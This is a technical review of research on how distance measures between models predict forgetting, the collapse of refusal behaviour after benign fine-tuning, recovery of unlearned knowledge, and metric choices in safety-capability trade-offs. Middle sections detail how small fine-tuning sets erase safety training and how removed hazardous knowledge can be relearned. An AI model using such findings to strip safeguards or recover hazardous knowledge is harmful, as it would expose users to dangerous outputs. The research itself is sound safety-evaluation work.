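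Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain why KL on digits predicts forgetting so well. They did find that training steps with a larger KL on digits tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. KL on the new task can predict forgetting across methods only if changes on that task spill over to other tasks at a similar rate for each method. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) measures this spillover as the KL on other tasks divided by the KL on the trained task. Two methods with the same KL on the new task but different ratios could harm performance on other tasks by very different amounts.

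### Weaker correlations in other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU with supervised fine-tuning, its MMLU score rose by 11.1 points and its average on other tests fell by 38.5. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere.

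For the two smallest models, forgetting had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with forward KL on the new task, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. This is based on 18 results, covering three tasks and three training methods for each model: GRPO, SFT on a larger model's responses, and "Self-SFT" on the starting model's own correct responses.

Pooling the tasks understates how well KL predicted forgetting, because KL reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 48.4 on MMLU, although the losses were similar. Within each task, the correlation between KL and loss, calculated from six published results, was about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, and the two kinds of SFT, since GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss for every model and task. KL was a poor guide to which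 kind of SFT would forget more, as the one with the higher KL lost *less* in four of six comparisons.

Self-SFT also complicates *RL's Razor*, because it shows that training on data close to the starting model doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close. Self-SFT trains on samples from the starting model with the wrong answers removed, which is the distribution the theorem identifies as closest. Yet the trained models moved far away and forgot a lot. Overfitting is a likely reason, because each prompt had at most five responses and training went through them twice. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new responses at the start of each pass, SFT reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting.

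Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested KL on models that learn new facts from documents. One collection, KUP, has 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models know. The other, BioASQ, consists of biomedical texts. They correlated per-token KL on the training domain with losses in instruction following and mathematics:

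| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four BioASQ correlations are negative, meaning that models with a higher KL tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level, and none does. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the law for this kind of training.

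Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that the model's earlier post-training had improved most, such as instruction following, mathematics and coding. Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Both quantities are calculated from the model's score before fine-tuning, so noise in that score inflates the correlation somewhat. Unlike a single KL value, this comparison can still show which abilities make up an alignment tax.

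### Between methods and within one

A distance can predict forgetting well across training methods without predicting it within any of them. Suppose three models trained with reinforcement learning have KLs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and each loses 1 point, while three trained with SFT have KLs of 2, 3 and 4 and each loses 10. The overall correlation is 0.92, but KL doesn't help a developer who has already chosen SFT predict which model will forget more. A distance can also predict forgetting within one method but not across several.

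Some evidence suggests that distance predicts forgetting within SFT. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different amounts and kinds of data and found that losses on questions the model had mastered rose with its divergence from the original model.

Results from evolution strategies are more mixed. This method tries random changes to all the weights and moves towards those that score well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that old-task performance fell as KL rose under evolution strategies, but stayed stable across a broad range of KL under GRPO, which was run with a KL penalty. The paper concludes that KL is less reliable for comparing the two methods.

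The contrast is even larger in Euclidean distance. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved four models 40.7 to 44.1 times as far as GRPO did, relative to the size of the original weights. The paper suggests that much of this movement may have little effect on reward, so damage is unlikely to be proportional to distance.

Other output distances can also fail to predict forgetting when models are trained with different methods. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples, to measure how far models' responses had drifted. An SFT model and a model trained on its own responses with guidance from a teacher had almost identical drift (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 83 percent of its earlier performance and the second 95 percent. The experiment was small,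 but the drift values were too close to have predicted this difference.

Changing the KL deliberately is a stronger test than correlating it with forgetting. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this within GRPO in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model learned 200 image classes in ten stages of 20. GRPO rewarded correct responses equally, although some had a much higher KL from the previous stage's model than others. In later stages, when all the responses to a prompt were correct, one variant rewarded only those with below-average KL. This reduced forgetting, while rewarding only the high-KL responses made it worse.

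Their full method, RaPO, adds a bonus that shrinks as a response's KL grows. They compared it with GRPO and with SFT under penalties on different distances. The table shows how far performance on earlier stages fell from its best level, in percentage points:

| Method | ImageNet-R, 10 stages | ImageNet-R, 20 stages | Object detection, 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.8 | 41.9 | 13.4 |
| SFT, Euclidean weight penalty | 39.4 | 45.7 | 14.2 |
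| SFT, Fisher weight penalty | 37.8 | 42.7 | 14.5 |
| SFT, penalty on outputs for new data | 26.8 | 40.4 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 17.4 | 6.7 |
| RaPO | 4.7 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

The two weight penalties made little difference, while the output penalty helped a great deal in two of the three settings. This fits the ranking from the toy task, but the weight penalties may also have done little because they were set too weak. RaPO also smooths the scale of rewards between stages, so lower KL may not explain all of its advantage over GRPO. The two simpler variants are better evidence that KL matters within this method.

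The KL must also be measured on the final model to predict forgetting. *CRAFT* (2026) trains on each new task separately and then merges the result into shared components, giving less weight to tasks that moved the model further. Across 11 tasks, those with a higher KL before merging tended to cause less forgetting (rank correlation −0.65), because the merge discarded most of their change.

An average distance can also hide which changes cause forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for tokens in SFT data that the model gave low probability while confidently predicting a different token. Leaving these tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. Two datasets could therefore produce the same average KL but very different amounts of forgetting, depending on how many of these tokens they contain.

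### Does preserving the model's internals explain more?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for a better explanation of forgetting inside the model (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for its circuit, a set of attention heads that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The original model's circuit had 297 heads. The circuit after SFT shared about 52 percent of them, and the circuit after reinforcement learning shared about 68 percent. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier skills than the SFT model, even though its KL from the original was higher.

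This result doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues defined KL on the old tasks, not the new one. Their reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Their result does suggest that outputs on old tasks can change a good deal without becoming less accurate, which would happen if the model merely reworded its answers.

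The evidence for circuits is preliminary too. The search used chemistry questions, so it found heads involved in the new task, and their survival may be weak evidence about instruction following or coding. Some overlap would also occur by chance. A random set of heads as large as the SFT circuit would include about 46 percent of the original circuit, not far below the 52 percent observed. For reinforcement learning, chance would give about 51 percent, so the observed 68 percent is more convincing. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much of the apparent loss comes from noise in the search.

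Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar contrast in activations. They measured how closely each trained language model's pattern of similarities between Wikipedia paragraphs matched the original model's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Unlike the L1 and L2 activation distances that did poorly on the toy task, this measure ignores rotations of the activations, so it might have ranked higher on that task. Neither this comparison of two training methods nor the circuit experiment can establish that, because almost any measure that separates reinforcement learning from SFT will appear to track forgetting.

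The best predictor may also depend on what counts as forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on a narrower range of data changes outputs quickly and internal representations slowly. After the outputs have changed but before the representations have changed much, a model can fail a test of an old ability even though other prompts, or its hidden activations, still reveal it. Output KL may therefore predict test failure well but still be a poor guide to whether the model has lost the ability.

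## Which distance best predicts whether safety survives further fine-tuning?

A model can lose its ability to refuse harmful requests in later training, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Companies often fine-tune aligned models for new jobs, so a measurement that predicted this loss would be valuable.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little further training it takes to weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples, then tested them on dangerous requests. Some versions had first received extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the share of dangerous requests each version answered harmfully and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

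| Starting model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after full fine-tuning | Harmful, after LoRA | MMLU, before | MMLU, after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
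| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

The refusal rate before fine-tuning did not predict the refusal rate after it. Three of the four versions that started with no harmful answers ended up less safe than the corresponding model without extra safety training. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) did much less damage here, but after 5,000 examples the three Llama versions trained that way gave harmful answers to 31 to 59 percent of the requests.

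Selecting the examples carefully didn't prevent the loss either. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but the Llama versions still answered 53 to 71 percent of the requests harmfully.

### A theory of how safety collapses

Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They measure the loss of a skill by the forward KL on that skill's own prompts, which is about half the squared Fisher distance for small steps. This can be computed only after fine-tuning has finished, so it can't serve as an early warning. The rest of the theory concerns how the damage arises.

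Suppose refusals are sensitive to only 1,000 directions in a model with 3 billion weights. An update in a random direction would have about one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so it would almost never harm safety. Fine-tuning often does harm safety, so its updates can't be in random directions.

Springer and colleagues propose three conditions under which training that begins harmlessly turns harmful:

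- The Fisher matrix for the skill has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest are close to zero.
- The first fine-tuning step has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If training follows the gradient in very small steps for a time t, the change in the weights is

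Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is the initial direction of travel, and the second describes how the path curves. By the second condition, the first term does almost no harm. By the third, Hg has a component in the sensitive directions. If γ is the length of that component, measured as a Fisher distance, the loss of the skill is about

½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Weight a helps with the new task, weight b controls refusals, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. At first the loss has no slope in b, so only a moves. As a grows, increasing b also reduces the loss, so b starts to rise. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the Fisher entry for b on dangerous prompts is 100, the KL on those prompts is about 12.5t⁴, which is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies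 the KL by 16, so to a developer this would look like a long period of little change followed by a sudden failure.

The argument describes a plausible mechanism, but the fourth-power law is less well supported than the paper suggests. Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, though this depends on the third condition. They did not measure the curvature that condition requires, because doing so takes too much computation for large models. If the first step overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the early damage grows with t², not t⁴.

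The proof also has a gap. The error in the Fisher approximation can be as large as the cube of the step, and the whole step grows in proportion to t. The error can therefore be of order t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. This error vanishes in the two-weight example because refusals there don't depend on a, but the general conditions don't require that. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, while most developers fine-tune with Adam.

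### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory. First, they estimated the Fisher matrix of each weight matrix from gradients on 100 safe responses to dangerous prompts, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell steeply. The steepness within the first 100 is better evidence than the overall fall, some of which is automatic because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any model.

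Second, they calculated an "overlap score", ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each fine-tuned model, using the compressed weights and gradients. This score is the squared Fisher distance on safe responses, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether that distance tracks the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and another model graded, on a scale from 1 to 5, how harmful the responses to 520 dangerous requests were.

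With full fine-tuning, harmful data and bad financial or medical advice generally produced much higher overlap scores than ordinary data. On Llama, those three datasets raised harmfulness from 1.11 to between 3.65 and 4.51, while ordinary data raised it to at most 1.77. But 100 innocuous-looking examples, which other researchers had chosen for their tendency to break safety, raised harmfulness to 3.70 even though their overlap was similar to that of ordinary data. On Qwen, 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice, although Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of ordinary datasets as substantially lower.

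With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which make the original model's Fisher matrix a less reliable guide. The score also has no sign, so training that made refusals more likely would get a high score too, because it would also move the model along sensitive directions.

None of these experiments followed harmfulness over the course of training, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

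### Are there directions that affect only safety?

Several proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own small set of directions in weight space. If it did, a developer could measure movement in those directions and ignore the rest. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters.

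They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find the directions in which each matrix had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions. For comparison, they kept an equally large part in random directions.

The alignment directions had a strong effect, but it was not specific to safety. Keeping them preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping random directions did, and also more of the rise in harmfulness. Measuring the size of the update would not have revealed this, because the alignment directions accounted for no more of its squared length than random directions did.

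Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse. They fine-tuned on mathematics data with some harmful responses mixed in, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy in mathematics, and accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions. The results held for models that had received only safety training and for one trained with DPO.

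The dominant directions of the harmful update overlapped most with those of the mathematics update. If the harmful and alignment updates shared a safety subspace, they should have overlapped more with each other. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts.

This is strong evidence against finding safety directions by subtracting one model's weights from another's, but weaker evidence that no such directions exist. The overlap measure averages over many dimensions, so two sets of 100 directions that share 99 score 0.99 even if the remaining one determines whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues also ranked directions by how far the weights moved, while Springer and colleagues rank them by how strongly they affect safe responses. The collapse theory would work just as well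 if those directions also mattered for other abilities, such as mathematics.

Guo and colleagues compared the Fisher matrices for refusals and science questions. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49.1 percent of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27.1 percent for science questions. Safety therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than general knowledge.

Guo and colleagues also tracked the largest eigenvalues, which they call sharpness, through training. Extra safety training reduced sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 ordinary examples then increased it by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the final layer. In the equivalent experiment with science questions, sharpness rose by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output, which connects the model's recognition of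 harmful requests to its refusals.

The choice of Fisher matrix makes this result hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, computed on prompts from the safety training set with refusals as the correct answers. The empirical Fisher shrinks when a model fits its data well, so sharpness could fall after safety training because the model refuses more often, and rise after ordinary fine-tuning because it refuses less often. The rise in sharpness would then be a result of the safety collapse rather than a cause, though this wouldn't explain why it appeared only in the last layers. Using gradients for outputs sampled from the model itself would help settle the question.

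In another experiment, they copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one. This closed 96.9 percent of the gap between the models in how strongly their first-token scores favored refusal. But a transformer calculates its next-token scores directly from that activation, so a result near 100 percent is unsurprising.

The evidence on recovery is more convincing. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. Even without more training, starting each response with a stock apology cut harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one Llama version and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. We would expect this if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. So a model can behave very differently from its safe starting point and still be only a few training steps away from behaving safely again.

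### Choosing layers by distance or by direction

In one experiment, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (*SafeMERGE*, 2025) compared Euclidean distance with a measure of direction in the same repair method. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and separately trained a "safe" adapter on examples of refusals. In every layer where the mathematics update looked unsafe, they replaced it with a weighted average of the two adapters.

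To judge whether an update ΔW looked unsafe, they used the difference V between the aligned model's weights and the base model's, and calculated

cosine similarity of ΔW and VVᵀΔW

Multiplying by VVᵀ emphasises the part of the update that lies in the directions alignment training used most. The similarity is high if this hardly changes the update's direction, and Djuhera and colleagues treated layers below a threshold as unsafe. They then ran the method with Euclidean distance as the criterion instead:

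| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen-2-7B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 11.3% | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| Repair by Euclidean distance | 42.1% | 17.4% | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Repair by cosine similarity | 78.5% | 8.8% | 72.9% | 8.2% |

Cosine similarity looks far better on both counts, but the comparison is fair only if the thresholds for both criteria were chosen equally well, and there is no sign that they were. Djuhera and colleagues tuned the cosine threshold for each model (0.75 for Llama and 0.65 for Qwen), but they don't report the threshold for Euclidean distance or how many layers it selected.

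The Euclidean results are also strangely bad. Llama scored 42.1 percent in mathematics, more than 30 points lower than before it had any mathematics fine-tuning. Choosing the wrong layers might cancel the benefit of fine-tuning, but it's less clear why it would make the model so much worse than it was at the start. An unsuitable threshold or mixing weight seems at least as likely to be the cause as the metric.

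The experiment also lacks a control that repairs the same number of randomly chosen layers. The cosine criterion selected about 29 layers in Llama, and Djuhera and colleagues found that repairing as few as eight reduced harmfulness substantially. An earlier method, SafeLoRA, uses the same cosine test but projects the selected updates onto the alignment directions instead of mixing in a safe adapter. With SafeLoRA, 15.1 percent of answers were still harmful. Much of SafeMERGE's advantage may therefore come from the safe adapter rather than from how it selects layers.

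Cosine similarity is also limited as a measure of safety. It doesn't depend on the length of an update, so one ten times as large gets the same score. This version, which compares ΔW with VVᵀΔW, doesn't depend on sign either. Reversing ΔW also reverses VVᵀΔW and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so an update that exactly undid the alignment training would score as high as one that repeated it.

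In SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues intervene when an update overlaps too little with the alignment directions, while Springer and colleagues' collapse theory predicts damage when an update overlaps too much with the sensitive directions. Both could be right because the two sets of directions are different, but a developer who treated them as interchangeable would draw opposite conclusions from the same update.

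### Removed knowledge and distance between weights

Unlearning raises a similar problem because later fine-tuning can bring the removed knowledge back. Developers would like to predict how well the removal will last. The distance here is how far unlearning itself moved the model, and developers hope that a larger move makes the knowledge harder to recover.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers that had to forget particular training pictures. After unlearning, the classifiers correctly identified about 50 percent of those pictures. Further training on only the other pictures raised this to nearly 100 percent. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50 percent after the same training, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information about those pictures.

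The Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted which classifiers would resist this relearning. So did linear mode connectivity, meaning that a network still works well at every point on the straight line between two sets of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues used the finding to design new unlearning methods, which resisted relearning better than existing ones. The success of these methods is better evidence than a correlation alone, because an unlearned network differs in many ways besides distance from one that never saw the pictures.

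The results were different for language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used several unlearning methods to remove facts about fictional authors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, with forget sets of three sizes. They then fine-tuned the models on retained data, forgotten data or both, and measured how much of the removed text the models could reproduce again.

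Distance alone gave some badly wrong predictions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an unlearning method called NPO, which adjusts all the weights a little, moved the model a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. Selective pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, moved it 192, more than 120 times as far. Yet more of the removed knowledge came back in the pruned model. After fine-tuning on retained and forgotten data together, the measure of recovered text rose by 0.257 with pruning and by 0.198 with NPO.

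Chen and colleagues propose a score for *which* weights moved, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). It needs only the two models and small samples of the forget and retain data. Each weight W_ij multiplies an input j, and that input may be more active on one kind of data than on the other. Let f_j and r_j be its typical activity on forget and retain data. The importance of the weight for each is

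- forget importance = |W_ij| × f_j / r_j
- retain importance = |W_ij| × r_j / f_j

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to avoid division by zero. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus the cosine similarity between the squared changes and the retain importances.

Take two weights of size 1. The first weight's input has activity 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and the second's has the reverse. The first weight therefore has a forget importance of 4 and a retain importance of 0.25, and the second has the reverse. If unlearning changes only the first weight, FRAG is 0.998 − 0.062, or about 0.94. If it changes both equally, FRAG is zero. Making both changes ten times as large would leave FRAG at zero but increase Euclidean distance tenfold.

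The reason to expect this to work comes from how gradients are calculated. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If an input is silent on retained data, fine-tuning on those data can't move the weights attached to it, so a change made there will survive. Chen and colleagues note that the argument is weaker when the fine-tuning includes forgotten data, which activate those inputs again. They therefore tested the score on that harder case. The table shows rank correlations with the amount of text recovered, so a good predictor of robustness should be close to −1:

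| | Euclidean distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both models | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both models, without the authors' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row matters because Chen and colleagues also designed a pruning method on the same principle as FRAG, so that method naturally scores well. Without it, FRAG kept most of its predictive power, while Euclidean distance lost nearly all of its predictive power.

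The correlations come from only 30 unlearned models, or 24 in the last row, and these aren't independent, since each method appears six times. FRAG also mainly separates pruning from methods that adjust all the weights. For three methods that adjust all the weights, the average scores are in the wrong order in both models. RMU, which scrambles activations, had the highest FRAG and the most recovery, while NPO had the lowest FRAG and the least recovery. The differences in score are tiny, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely. The score would be of some help to a developer choosing between pruning and ordinary unlearning, but it could mislead one choosing between NPO and RMU.

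### The same outputs with different recovery

An output distance such as KL can't guarantee that safety will survive further fine-tuning, because two models with identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds.

Suppose a model's answer to a forgotten question is a × b, where a and b are two of its weights, and the right answer is 1. The original model has a = b = 1. Unlearning sets b to zero. Multiplying a by any number then makes no difference to the output, which stays at zero. But the gradient for b is proportional to a, so it makes a large difference to how fast the answer returns. The table shows the output after one training step on the forgotten answer, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.01:

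| Weights (a, b) | Output before | After one step of gradient descent | After one step of Adam | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

All three models give the same output on every prompt, so KL, total variation and every other output distance cannot distinguish them, even though one recovers the whole answer in a single step. Their Euclidean distances from the original model differ but don't predict how fast they recover, since the furthest model recovers fastest and the second furthest recovers slowest. The models recover at different speeds because their outputs differ in how strongly they respond to changes in the weights. Gradients measure this sensitivity, and its effect on recovery depends on the optimiser. Adam reduces the gap between the fastest and slowest model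 from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. If a guarantee that recovery will take at least a certain number of steps is based only on a quantity that function-preserving rescalings leave unchanged, it must hold for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that recovers fastest. They apply this to measures of how much information a model contains about the removed data. Rescaling also leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so the same limit applies to any output distance.

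They also tested the idea on two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was trained on data without hazardous biology texts. Under plain gradient descent, the filtered model at first seemed slower to learn the missing knowledge. Rescaling could remove or reverse that difference without changing either model's outputs. The tests show that a comparison of recovery speeds can depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but they covered only three random seeds and a limited number of training steps, so they don't show that filtering is useless.

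The proof rules out a guarantee, but an output distance might still predict recovery reasonably well among models that came from the same original by ordinary unlearning, with no deliberate rescaling. Chen and colleagues compared FRAG with Euclidean distance but not with KL, so their results don't show whether it does. Even if it does, that would be a weak basis for releasing a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can also choose the units and the optimiser.

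## Are reported trade-offs between safety and capability artifacts of the metric?

If two correct distances can give different rankings of how much interventions changed a model, the size of the alignment tax might also depend on how researchers measure it. Whether it does depends on the type of claim. Some papers report that one model is safer but less capable than another, which requires only a safety score and a capability score for each model. Others report a rate, such as the capability lost per unit of KL, which also requires a distance. A few claim that no method can avoid the trade-off, which requires an argument that covers methods nobody has tried.

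### What a change of scale can alter

Strictly increasing rescalings of safety and capability scores don't change which models are on the Pareto frontier, because the frontier depends only on which models score higher on each measure. For example, suppose one model scores 90 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 80 and 70. After squaring the safety scores and taking the logarithm of the capability scores, the first model is still safer and the second is still more capable. Switching from KL to Euclidean distance can't affect this trade-off either, because neither score involves a distance between models.

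Slopes do depend on the scale. Replacing safety s with f(s) and capability c with g(c) changes the slope of the frontier from dc/ds to

(g′(c) / f′(s)) × dc/ds

The factor in brackets usually varies along the curve, so rescaling can bend a straight line. Here are six invented checkpoints from one safety training run. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

| General score | Harmful answers | Log-odds of a harmful answer |
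|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 0 |
| 69 | 26.9% | −1 |
| 68 | 11.9% | −2 |
| 67 | 4.7% | −3 |
| 66 | 1.8% | −4 |
| 65 | 0.7% | −5 |

The first point of capability lost comes with a drop of 23 percentage points in harmful answers, and the last with a drop of 1.1. On a percentage scale, the curve has an elbow near 5 percent, beyond which further safety gains seem to require much larger losses of capability. The same checkpoints lie on a straight line, with no elbow, when plotted on a log-odds scale.

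Most safety and capability scores combine several tests. Stretching the scale of one test before averaging can change even which model has the higher average.

### Dividing the cost by a distance

Interventions A and B from the opening example both cut harmful answers from 20 to 5 percent. Suppose that each also costs 2 points of general score:

| Invented figures | Intervention A | Intervention B |
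|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training | 5% | 5% |
| General score lost | 2 points | 2 points |
| Points lost per nat of per-token KL | 200 | 40 |
| Points lost per unit of weight distance | 0.2 | 1 |

Intervention B loses one-fifth as much capability as A per unit of KL divergence, while A loses one-fifth as much as B per unit of weight distance. Yet the two interventions have equal safety and capability scores, which are what matter to a user. Dividing by distance also rewards changes that affect neither score. If B's developers added a formatting change of this kind that doubled its KL divergence, its capability loss per nat would halve.

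*SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, defines a "capability alignment ratio" as the gain in quality since the start divided by a cumulative drift score. Suppose one system gains 4 points with a drift of 0.2 and a second gains 9 points with a drift of 0.5. Their ratios are 20 and 18, so the first system looks more efficient. Taking the square root of the drift leaves the order of the drifts unchanged, but the ratios become 8.9 and 12.7, and the second system now looks more efficient. Researchers sometimes plot results against √KL instead of KL, so such a reversal could happen in practice.

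Measuring capability loss per unit of KL could still be useful to a developer with a fixed KL budget. It doesn't allow a fair comparison between training methods, because the same KL can have different effects under different methods and predicts forgetting only imperfectly.

### When nine points is a large change

A fall in harmful answers from 10 to 1 percent and a fall from 50 to 41 percent are both 9 percentage points. In log-odds, the falls are 2.40 and 0.36. The first removes nine-tenths of the harmful answers, and the second removes less than a fifth.

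The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are the natural unit for total harm, because both changes prevent the same number of harmful answers over an equal number of requests. For an attacker who can try ten times, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. If the tries are independent, that chance drops from 65 to 10 percent in the first case, but only from 99.9 to 99.5 percent in the second.

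Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent, and the success rate per attempt can differ even more from the share of harmful behaviours elicited at least once. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* compares two kinds of safety training, ThinkSafe and OPSA, using human-written jailbreak prompts. For Qwen3-8B, 1.4 percent of attempts succeeded after ThinkSafe and 0.7 percent after OPSA, but at least one prompt elicited 90.6 percent of the 159 harmful behaviours after ThinkSafe and 61.6 percent after OPSA. For R1-Distill-1.5B, a smaller model, OPSA had the higher success rate per attempt (31.5 against 26.1 percent) but the lower share of behaviours elicited (96.9 against 100 percent). Rescaling one measure could not reverse the order of the methods like this, because the two measures combine the attempts differently.

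The choice of scale also affects how large a change in capability appears. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the benchmark barely separated them. A fall from 97.0 to 96.4 percent on a mathematics test is only 0.6 percentage points, but it means 20 percent more errors. Such a small difference could also be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

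Researchers had a similar dispute over abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from scoring that gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent.

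Jason Wei, who helped popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied that all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes what people want, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. The scoring rule can therefore explain the shape of some performance curves, but not all.

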